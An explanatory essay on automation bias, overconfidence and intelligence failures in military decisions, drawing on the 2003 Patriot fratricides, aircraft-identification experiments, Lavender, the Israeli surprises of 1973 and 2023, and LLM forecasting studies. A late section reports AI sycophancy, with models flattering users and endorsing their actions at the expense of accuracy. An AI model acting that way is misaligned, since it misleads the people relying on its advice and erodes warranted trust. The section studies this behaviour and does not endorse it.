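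Algorithm aversion is the opposite error. According to research cited in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), people distrust a system more after it fails, even if it is normally very reliable. An officer who has seen software mistake a tractor for a tank may dismiss its next warning, even when the warning is correct. The same crew can make both errors within minutes. The Vincennes crew believed one stray transponder code and overlooked an accurate altitude reading.

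Telling crews to trust machines less therefore doesn't help much, because they would reject more right recommendations as well as more wrong ones. They need to know in which situations the machine tends to be wrong.

### How better software can let more errors through

People tend to check a machine's output less carefully when they rarely find errors in it. The table uses invented numbers to show how this can affect 1,000 recommendations.

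| Software | Wrong recommendations | Share that reviewers catch | Wrong ones that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Good | 30 | 10% | 27 |
| Very good | 10 | 10% | 9 |

Replacing the mediocre software with the good software removes 70 per cent of the wrong recommendations, but more wrong recommendations get through because the reviewers have almost stopped checking. With the very good software, fewer get through than with the mediocre software. However, the reviewers now catch one error in ten instead of eight in ten, so they add little protection if conditions arise that the software can't handle.

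There is some evidence that people pay less attention as automation becomes more accurate. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The review doesn't establish how much attention people lose for each gain in accuracy, so nobody can say in general whether a more accurate system will make the joint performance of person and machine better or worse.

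Checking machine advice less is sometimes sensible. If software estimates fuel correctly 99 times in 100 and a mistake causes an hour's delay, recalculating every figure isn't worth the effort. A targeting mistake can get people killed, which justifies far more checking.

### The British Tornado, 22 March 2003

The Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them with software and launches interceptor missiles. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Its designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space (Hawley, *Patriot Wars*, 2017). The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to confuse.

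Late on 22 March 2003 (GMT), two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to their base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. An American Patriot missile destroyed the second one as it began its descent at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry.

The Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The crew saw its symbol coming straight at them and had about one minute to decide. They queried the track using Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), which sends a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers with a code. They got no reply. They fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed.

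The battery's crew had little else to check. The Tornado should have been able to reply in two IFF modes, but the battery had not loaded the codes for one of them. The other mode worked at the battery, but the aircraft's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and no warning light alerted the airmen. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They also had no wider picture of the aircraft around them.

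The IFF query wasn't an independent check, because the software already counted a missing IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile. The faulty transponder therefore helped produce the wrong label and then seemed to confirm it.

The British inquiry also criticised the classification criteria. Programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, rather than only the weapons Iraq was known to have, which made them so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry added that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

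US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, as *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports. That seems fair, because the crew made the check they had, its result was wrong, and waiting would probably have killed them if the missile had been real. The worse judgments came earlier, from the people who wrote the criteria, trained the crew to trust them and deployed the battery without its communications.

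### The American F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby. Even in automatic mode, a battery could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. This safeguard failed eleven days after the first shootdown.

Two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back from central Iraq to the carrier Kitty Hawk when Patriot units reported an incoming ballistic missile. In Hawley's account there was no missile, and the Army later attributed the track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. The Patriot's newer interceptor, which steers itself into its target, searched for the missile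 and found one of the jets. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account of the shootdown. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the command post, which marked the track as a missile. A second battery then reported the same thing. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command post ordered two missiles launched.

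The two versions differ on whether anybody decided to fire. They may describe the same spoken order, because Hawley writes that the order to make the launchers ready amounted to an order to engage. He led the Army's study of operator performance in the shootdowns, and his version explains how the launch happened, which Central Command's summary doesn't. If he is right, the commanders had added a human step, but the director did not recognise it as the last one before launch.

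The agreement between the batteries may have been weak evidence that they were right. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT and a longstanding critic of the Patriot, suggested in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) that batteries placed close together had picked up one another's radar signals and generated false targets. If so, the same interference could have misled both batteries, a common-cause error. Postol's explanation is a hypothesis, and neither the Army nor Raytheon, the manufacturer, would discuss it with the magazine.

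An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

### Why Patriot crews trusted the system

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF mode performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". The Patriot's displays, software and largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack rather than the war in Iraq.

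In that war, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. The board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at about 4,000 to 1. Together, the some 60 Patriot units had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy, so even a very rare failure was likely to happen at least once.

The system hardly ever went wrong across all those observations, but it went wrong in 2 of the 11 engagements (18 per cent) in which American units fired. A crew about to fire needs to know the second error rate, but from daily experience they would have expected one closer to the first.

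The Army had evidence from earlier operational tests that the Patriot software could misclassify aircraft, but it never covered the problem in operator training, according to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). The Army's own inquiry criticised that training as "rote drills" and called the system too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Units also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air.

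Hawley classifies the shootdowns as automation bias but warns against blaming the operators too much, because they did what the Army had taught them. In a 1992 paper, he had warned against running the Patriot in automatic mode, and he says one of the Army's investigators later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley's account favors himself, but the test results support him.

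The job was also hard to do well. In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." People are poor at watching a screen when almost nothing goes wrong, and when something does, they first have to work out what the machine has been doing.

The Air Force reacted to the second shootdown by forbidding Patriot units to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this took the Patriot out of the fight, since a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the restriction did no harm. It may have been a reasonable way to protect thousands of friendly flights, but it resembles algorithm aversion across a whole force. Two conspicuous errors led commanders to give up a defence that had stopped at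 least eight of the nine missiles it engaged.

### What 9,000 people did with advice about an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn ran a survey experiment to measure how readily people take a machine's advice. It included 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to say whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether its recommendation was right.

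People who knew least about AI changed their answers 20 per cent of the time after the AI made a recommendation. Those with a moderate background in AI did so 25 per cent of the time, and those with the most did so 16 per cent of the time. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

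Self-confidence mattered too. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, while those with perfect scores switched 18 per cent of the time. People also switched more often in the harder rounds.

The curve shows how often people changed their minds, and some of those changes corrected a mistake, so a high rate of switching is only indirect evidence of automation bias. The differences are also small, and all the measured factors together explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in who switched. The pattern is reason to doubt that a brief introduction to AI will make people more careful, but it can't be used to predict what any one operator will do.

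### West Point cadets compared with the public

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or under and had attended university. The main results cover only AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the right answer.

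| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Answers correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, estimated share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were about half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice. They also paid more attention to how the adviser was described, changing their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not. The public barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that military education may be the reason.

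A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that the cadets were much better at the task. With two possible answers, the public's practice score of 52 per cent is about what guessing would produce, and a person who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The cadets had better reason to keep their first answer. The researchers adjusted for practice scores and still found a difference, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. In the same analysis, neither knowledge of AI nor attitudes towards it predicted who followed wrong advice, which weakens the case that teaching about AI protected the cadets.

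In most of the rounds counted in the last row of the table, the cadets had probably given the right answer already and had no reason to switch. The row therefore doesn't support Kahn and colleagues' interpretation that aversion is far more common than bias. The advice was right in about half of the rounds, so 44.4 per cent of all rounds is nearly nine in ten of those with right advice. If all of these were rejections, the cadets' first answer would have been wrong nearly nine times in ten in those rounds, although they had got 77 per cent right during practice. The study is decent evidence about errors of commission but poor evidence about aversion. It couldn't measure errors of omission, because nobody could revise an answer without first receiving advice.

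### A robot's advice on whether to kill

Holbrook and colleagues found much greater deference in two experiments published in 2024 as *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw a rapid series of aerial images, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say from memory which it showed. A robot then gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a simulated missile.

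The robot's opinions were random, yet when it disagreed with participants, they reversed their answer in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. A physically present robot had no more influence than one on a screen. In the second experiment, participants trusted the most humanlike virtual robot slightly more than the least humanlike one.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with the cadets' results, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only the cases in which the robot disagreed, while the West Point figures include rounds in which wrong advice matched a wrong first answer. Still, the gap is large. A likely reason is that the cadets could compare an aircraft with a guide to its features, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to weigh against a robot that seemed confident. People appear to resist wrong advice much better when they have something to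 check it against.

### From a survey to a targeting cell

In all three studies, as in military work, a person under time pressure has to judge an ambiguous object after receiving a machine's advice. The studies otherwise resemble the last minute of a Patriot crew's decision more than a staff's preparation of targets. No lives depended on the participants' answers. Each participant also worked alone, whereas several people work on a military target, and an officer may hesitate to reopen something that colleagues have approved.

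The advice in the studies was also no better than a coin toss over the whole test, though participants didn't know this. Staff using Maven or Lavender see many good recommendations before a bad one. Ten rounds with an unfamiliar adviser can't produce the complacency that Hawley describes, which builds up over months of success, so the experiments probably understate that danger. They may overstate the danger of not knowing a system's weaknesses, since professionals who know a system well should know some of them.

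Evidence on serving personnel is thinner and mostly concerns attitudes. Kahn and colleagues cite Paul Lushenko's 2025 conjoint experiment on the US military, in which respondents judged hypothetical systems that differed in several features at once. According to their summary, his work, including a survey of cadets with Robert Sparrow, found that some military groups trust AI in theory but are conservative about how to use and supervise it. An officer can hold that view and still miss a wrong recommendation at the end of a long shift. Kahn and colleagues describe their own study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but its participants were not yet officers. They recommend repeating it with sergeants, mid-career officers and other services.

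### Lavender and the errors its users accepted

Israel's use of its Lavender system in Gaza at first looks like automation bias on a huge scale. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call described how the army had used it, based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender rated people by how closely their data resembled those of known militants. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man. The army knew from testing a sample that Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

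If that rate held for all 37,000 people whom Lavender reportedly marked, about 3,700 of them were not militants. Checking the target's sex would catch an error only if the target was a woman. A male police officer or aid worker whose phone records resembled a militant's would pass this check.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence rather than a list of people to attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues point instead to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. They rely on a later Washington Post investigation by Elizabeth Dwoskin.

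These explanations describe different failures. Officers who believe that a machine is nearly always right, when it isn't, show automation bias. If commanders know that one name in ten is wrong and approve the list anyway, they have decided how many mistaken killings to tolerate. Training officers to be sceptical would help with automation bias but would do little about the second failure, because sceptical officers would still be working to the error rate their commanders had accepted.

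Both could have happened. Commanders may have set the threshold, and junior officers may have treated it as proof. To find out, an investigator would need to know how long officers spent on each name, what other evidence they opened and how many names they rejected. Neither the officers' testimony nor the military's denial includes this information. The testimony is detailed but anonymous, and the denial comes from the institution under suspicion. If officers did learn of a 10 per cent error rate and then checked only whether each name was a woman's, the main fault lay with those who set the procedure.

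### Training, displayed uncertainty and deciding first

After 2003, the Army tried to solve this problem through training. It added incidents like the two shootdowns to Patriot crews' exercises and taught the crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks accepting that the system can be wrong was perhaps the most important change. But by 2017 the Army had not made the training much longer, and operators still moved on before they became proficient. In operational tests, crews still made similar errors, particularly when something unexpected happened. They had learned to recognise the failures they had practised but remained vulnerable to new ones. Hawley recommends training crews on many more cases that are difficult and unfamiliar, so that they learn when to check the software's output more closely.

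Another remedy is to tell users how reliable the advice is. In the aircraft experiments, a simple description of the adviser's testing led the cadets to trust the tested adviser more. It could not make them more accurate, because the researchers had made both advisers right equally often. A description of the whole system also gives users no information about the case in front of them. A Patriot crew would have gained more from a note that the track fitted a broad class of missiles but no weapon Iraq was known to have. Software can display such doubts only if its designers have anticipated them and tested whether the displayed confidence matches the software's actual accuracy.

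A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues summarise, found that design measures work best when they make users engage critically with the AI's output and verify it. Explanations that are too simple or take too much effort to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

Asking people to decide before they see the advice should help, because they have to examine the evidence first. Every participant in the three experiments did this, and Holbrook's participants still deferred to the robot most of the time. None of the studies had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so they can't show how much deciding first helped. The method also records each person's first judgment, which makes it possible to count how often the software changed a right answer to a wrong one. It suits planned strikes, for which staff have days, but a crew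 with one minute doesn't have time to make every judgment twice.

### When a human approver is a safeguard

After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. In 2004, the Army laboratory where Hawley worked similarly recommended that soldiers make the final decision to fire. By 2017 Hawley had become more doubtful. He wrote that it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated weapon reliably. In his experience, officials often considered the requirement for human control met if somebody was sitting at the console. An automated system with a poorly trained crew is then fully automatic in practice, even if it is officially under human control.

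Software still fails in unusual situations, so removing the person isn't a solution either. But operators who insisted on approving every shot during a mass missile attack could fall behind and let missiles through. The case for human approval is therefore weakest in missile defence and strongest for planned strikes on people and buildings, where waiting a day seldom leads to deaths.

Even there, an approver protects people only if the approver has evidence the software hasn't already used, enough time to look at it and a real chance to refuse. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide, and their check repeated the machine's own reasoning. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case had the authority to hold fire but didn't realise what his order would do. Lavender's users, if +972's sources are right, had information about one trait, which could reveal only a small share of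 the errors. All three cases would have satisfied a rule that merely requires a human approver.

Commanders can partly measure whether people trust the software too much. If an approver has accepted all of the last 500 recommendations, the software may have been flawless or the approver may have stopped reading them. An independent team could tell which by re-examining a random sample of the approved targets without seeing the software's recommendations.

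## Overconfident estimates and unchallenged assumptions

An officer deciding whether to overrule software needs to know how often their own judgment is right, and most people overestimate this. Overconfidence also affects judgments made without software, such as whether to attack and whether an enemy is about to attack.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of judgments that prove true. Suppose an intelligence officer makes 20 judgments and gives each a 90 per cent chance of being right. If 18 prove true, the officer is well calibrated. If only 12 do, the officer is overconfident, and a commander who trusted the stated figure would have expected 2 mistakes but got 8. A single mistake doesn't show overconfidence, because even a well-calibrated officer will get about one in ten such judgments wrong.

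Researchers often measure forecasts with the Brier score, where lower is better. They count an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, square the difference between that number and the stated probability, and average the results.

- Says 90%, 18 of 20 true: (18 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81) / 20 = 0.09
- Says 90%, 12 of 20 true: (12 × 0.01 + 8 × 0.81) / 20 = 0.33
- Says 60%, 12 of 20 true: (12 × 0.16 + 8 × 0.36) / 20 = 0.24

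The overconfident officer would have done better by admitting ignorance and answering 50 per cent to everything, which always scores 0.25. The same officer could have scored 0.24 by saying 60 per cent, without knowing anything more.

### Friedman's survey of 1,894 officials

Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 people at four military colleges in the United States, Canada and Europe (*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, 2025). They were mostly civilian officials and officers at about the rank of colonel, from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Each person estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

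Statements that the officials considered 90 per cent likely were true only about 57 per cent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 per cent of them did worse than they would have by answering 50 per cent every time. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they had useful knowledge, but their overconfidence cancelled it out. Using words instead of numbers didn't help, as statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 per cent of the time.

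The officials also tended towards false positives, accepting statements that were untrue. To check that the wording of his questions hadn't caused this, Friedman asked half of a group how likely it was that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and asked the other half the reverse. The two average answers should add up to 100 per cent. Across 280 such pairs they added up to 110 per cent. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* quotes his explanation that officials tend towards "confirming rather than refuting possibilities they are asked to consider". A staff may therefore get a different answer if it asks only whether the enemy is preparing an attack than if it also asks whether the enemy is holding an exercise or bluffing.

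Some participants, chosen at random, first spent about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been. They scored 0.274 on average, against 0.291 for the rest, almost entirely because they became more cautious. The improvement is impressive for two minutes of reading, but their average was still worse than 0.25. They took the survey immediately afterward, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

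The survey measures quick intuitions, not the considered work of a staff. Records of real intelligence work are more mixed. Friedman cites an analysis of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident. Warning analysts like these against overconfidence could make them even more underconfident, so an agency should check its own analysts' record for overconfidence before training them.

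### Overconfidence and the decision to attack

Dominic Johnson, then at Princeton, and his colleagues had 200 volunteers each play the leader of a fictional country in a computer war game to look for a link between overconfidence and aggression. The overconfident players were more likely to go to war and did worse when they fought. *Overconfidence is a disadvantage in war, finds study* (2006), a New Scientist report, quotes the researchers: "Those who expected to do best tended to do worst." Men were more overconfident than women, but within each sex, testosterone levels were unrelated to how well players expected to do.

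The researchers measured the players' confidence but did not manipulate it, so they can't show that it caused the attacks. Poor understanding of a game, for example, could lead people both to overrate themselves and to attack rashly. The volunteers also had no real army or country to lose. Still, the result fits a common explanation of war. If two states each put their own chance of winning at 70 per cent, at least one of them is wrong, and both may prefer fighting to a compromise.

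Overconfidence may still benefit a state. Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, simulated many states competing over time and found that overconfident ones could outlast more accurate ones, partly because they took opportunities that cautious states passed up. In the simulation, overconfident states could gain while their neighbours lost, even though their estimates were wrong and wars became more frequent. But a commander still needs an accurate estimate to judge whether tomorrow's attack will succeed.

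### Israel in October 1973

Overconfidence is harder to correct when a whole organisation shares the belief behind it. In 1973 Israeli military intelligence assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israelis later called this "the conception". The assumption rested on good intelligence and had once been correct. But like the database entry for the Minab school, it became outdated, because in late 1972 the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, decided to fight without those weapons.

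The following autumn, Egypt and Syria massed troops on both fronts. King Hussein of Jordan secretly warned the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, and Soviet advisers' families suddenly left Egypt and Syria. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, explained the Egyptian build-up as an exercise and still considered war improbable. Benjamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in Southern Command, wrote two reports in early October arguing that the exercise could be cover for an attack, but his superior did not pass them on. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October, hours after an agent's warning finally persuaded Israeli leaders that war was coming.

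The Agranat Commission, which investigated for the government, found that military intelligence had received plenty of warning but had held to the conception. It recommended removing Zeira and the chief of staff, David Elazar. Zeira's confidence is easier to understand in light of the spring of 1973, when Elazar prepared for an attack that Zeira thought unlikely and no attack came.

### Israel in October 2023

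On 7 October 2023 the Palestinian armed group Hamas broke through the fence around Gaza, killed more than 1,200 people in Israel and seized 251 others. The Israeli army had believed that Hamas was deterred and wanted calm for economic reasons, according to army findings in TRT World's *Israeli army admits 'colossal failure' in October 7 probe*. Officers also firmly believed that intelligence would warn them before any attack, so the lack of a warning seemed to confirm that Hamas was deterred.

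Israeli intelligence already had Hamas's invasion plan, which it called "Jericho Wall". Ynetnews' *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* reports that the plan reached Israel in 2018 and that officers dismissed it as unrealistic. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, first heard of it two weeks into the war, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*.

A sergeant in the signals-intelligence Unit 8200, known as "V", saw that Hamas was rehearsing the plan. V warned senior intelligence officers that it was "no longer a plan only on paper", in an email quoted by IDA, an American defence research institute. The Jerusalem Post writes that intelligence staff dismissed contrary information or reinterpreted it to fit the accepted view. Hamas encouraged that view through deception. The army's inquiry also found that its analysts had become less familiar with the enemy's language, religion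 and culture, according to Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025).

In November 2025 a panel led by the retired general Sami Turgeman reported on the army's 25 inquiries, after interviewing about 80 officials. It identified six main causes (Lappin, *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*). The panel found that army units had "high-quality and exceptional intelligence" (TRT World, *Israel's army chief calls for 'systemic' probe into October 7 'failures'*), but that the army had not raised its readiness.

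The Center for Israel Education (2025) compares the army's findings with those of the Agranat Commission. Both inquiries found that Israel had underestimated the enemy, missed warning signs and left its forces unprepared. Only the 2025 inquiry found that Israel had relied heavily on surveillance technology. In The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas*, Yossi Melman, an Israeli journalist who writes about intelligence, said the services "fell in love with their gadgets."

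These are the army's conclusions about itself, and they hardly cover the politicians who shared the assumption and based policy on it. Helm (2026) reports in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* that on the third anniversary of the attack, Israel was still waiting for an independent state commission.

### Why separate warnings may not add up

Analysts can judge each warning sign reasonably and still underestimate the chance of an attack because they don't combine the signs. Suppose they put the chance of an attack at 1 per cent, or odds of 1 to 99. They then see a sign that is five times as likely if an attack is coming as if it isn't. The odds rise to 5 to 99, or about 5 per cent, and the analysts conclude that the enemy is probably holding an exercise. After three more independent signs of the same strength, the odds should be 625 to 99, or about 86 per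 cent. But if the analysts explain away each sign and return to 1 per cent before they look at the next, their estimate will never rise above 5 per cent.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat related signs as independent. A large military exercise involves troop movements, bridging equipment and radio traffic, so together these signs may be only slightly stronger evidence of war than any one of them. Analysts who counted each one separately would predict a war whenever a neighbour held a large exercise.

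Richard Betts, an American political scientist, argued in 1978 that intelligence failures of this kind are inevitable. He wrote that in the best-known cases, the information had usually been collected, and the leaders who used it made the worst mistakes. The evidence is ambiguous, and nobody can interpret it without assumptions. Each remedy also has drawbacks. If analysts always report the worst case, leaders pay for repeated mobilisations and then stop listening. If an agency appoints a devil's advocate to argue against every conclusion, colleagues come to treat the objections as routine. People neglect reforms as the disaster that prompted them fades from memory.

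Israel's experience supports Betts. After 1973, its military intelligence set up a department to argue against prevailing views, and that department still existed when Israel was surprised again in 2023. But his argument shouldn't excuse every failure, such as leaving the chief of staff unaware of a captured invasion plan, or guarding a border thinly when the army can't rule out an attack. Betts concluded that states should prepare to survive surprises as well as try to predict them.

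### Doubts about groupthink

*50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026) lists groupthink among the patterns that returned before the Hamas attack. The psychologist Irving Janis, who popularized the term in 1972, argued that when a close-knit group is under pressure, members' wish to agree can override their judgment, so they keep their doubts to themselves and believe that everyone else is convinced. His main example was President Kennedy's decision to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961.

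Janis chose well-known fiascos and looked for symptoms in them, so he could not show how often close-knit groups with the same symptoms decide well. Later experiments gave his theory mixed support, and close-knit groups did not consistently make worse decisions. Historians with access to more documents have suggested that Kennedy's concern for his political standing explains much of what Janis attributed to his advisers' wish to agree.

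Groupthink theory fits the two Israeli cases poorly. Siman-Tov and V spoke up, but they were junior people outside the groups that made the decisions, and officers above them blocked or discounted what they wrote. Friedman's officials were overconfident when answering alone. Discussion can reduce or increase overconfidence, and he notes that groups whose members already agree are the most likely to become more extreme. "Groupthink" is a fair description of an organisation that shares a mistaken belief, but it doesn't explain how the organisation came to share it.

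### How well language models forecast

Language models can be overconfident too, though by 2026 the results depended heavily on what researchers let the models use. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave four Claude and two Qwen models 3,000 yes-or-no questions from the betting site Polymarket, with no internet access. On events after the models' training, the Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. This was only slightly better than the 0.216 they would have scored by giving the average rate of "yes" as the answer to every question. Only 34 of these later questions concerned geopolitics, too few to rank the models on that subject.

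*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested models on 300 questions from Kalshi, another betting site, and found them overconfident. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.227, which the paper compares with 0.15 to 0.20 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests. The comparison is rough because the human scores came from different questions.

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) asked two models whether armed conflicts would escalate. For the conflicts with the least coverage, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters answered "yes" every time. A simple statistical formula detected signals that both models missed, using only eleven numbers about recent events and without the country's name. This matters because armed forces may need forecasts most for places that few people have written about.

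Specialised systems do much better. They search the news, combine several forecasts and correct the result statistically. In November 2025 Alur, Stadie and colleagues claimed in *AIA Forecaster* that their system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a running test of forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically level with them. In September AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a public contest with hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

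Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares improving software with human forecasts made in 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in this objection because it sells human forecasts, but the institute that runs ForecastBench admits the same weakness and has planned a new human round. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that Metaculus's professional forecasters did better than the best bots in four quarterly comparisons up to mid-2025. The evidence now suggests that the best systems are about as accurate as the best people on ordinary public questions, and probably much more accurate than most officials. The size of the gap between these systems and officials is a guess, because nobody has compared officials and models on Friedman's questions.

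Military staffs often need answers to "if" questions, such as what an enemy will do if they strike a particular base. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that models did significantly worse on such questions. The models have improved since, but nobody has published a comparable test of the newer ones. None of these tests included secret intelligence or an enemy trying to deceive the forecaster.

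### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Training can cause it because people who rate answers tend to prefer those that support them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model too agreeable. Later that year, in a study mainly of personal dilemmas and quarrels, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In their experiments, participants who received flattering answers became more convinced they were right and trusted the flattering model more. An officer's impression that a model is helpful is therefore a poor test of whether it is sycophantic.

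In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) found no such deference in one business task. They had OpenAI's o4-mini advise a finance executive who wanted to put more money into a division that had lost money since he first backed it. The model supported him in none of 500 trials. When he instead proposed moving the money elsewhere after such losses, it supported him in only 63 of 500 trials. Its advice doesn't look especially sound, since it rarely supported either proposal.

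The results vary by model and prompt. In the study of premature decisions described earlier, five of six models were more supportive when the user was emotional. None of these experiments used military material, so they can't establish how often a model would endorse a commander's bad plan.

### Persisting with a failing plan

People often put more into a failing course of action because they chose it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. In a 1976 experiment, business students playing executives gave the most new money to a division when they had chosen it and it had then done badly. Generals who send more troops into a failed offensive may be doing the same thing.

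Barkett and colleagues repeated the experiment with o4-mini. The model chose one of two divisions to fund, was told whether that division had succeeded or failed, and then divided another 20 million dollars between the two. Unlike the students, it gave its original choice less after failure (an average of 4.65 million) than after success (14.41 million).

The result changed with the model's role. Two copies of the model discussing the decision as equals concentrated the money on the failing division in 99.2 per cent of trials, compared with 46.2 per cent when one copy was in charge and the other advised. In another version, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for 20 years, held stock options tied to it and was going through a divorce. It gave that division 69 per cent of the money on average.

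There are reasons to be cautious about these last results. The published averages for the paired copies are inconsistent, since groups that average 0.46 and 0.99 can't produce an overall average of 0.49. The executive with stock options also had a financial reason to support his division, so the model may have been playing a selfish character competently. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned money already spent. It is too early to say whether models in general share this human failure.

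The experiment did not involve a campaign or any deaths, but it suggests that staff who ask a model whether to continue an offensive should describe the situation in a fresh session, without saying who chose the plan or that the model wrote it.

### A good adviser to a mistaken user

A model can be better calibrated than an officer and still reinforce the officer's assumptions. Suppose an Israeli officer in 2023 had asked how many work permits for Gazans would keep Hamas quiet through the winter. A model might have estimated the effect of permits quite well, but the officer would have been assuming that Hamas wanted quiet. A calibration score covers only the questions people ask, so the model's score would not have dropped if nobody had asked whether Hamas was about to invade.

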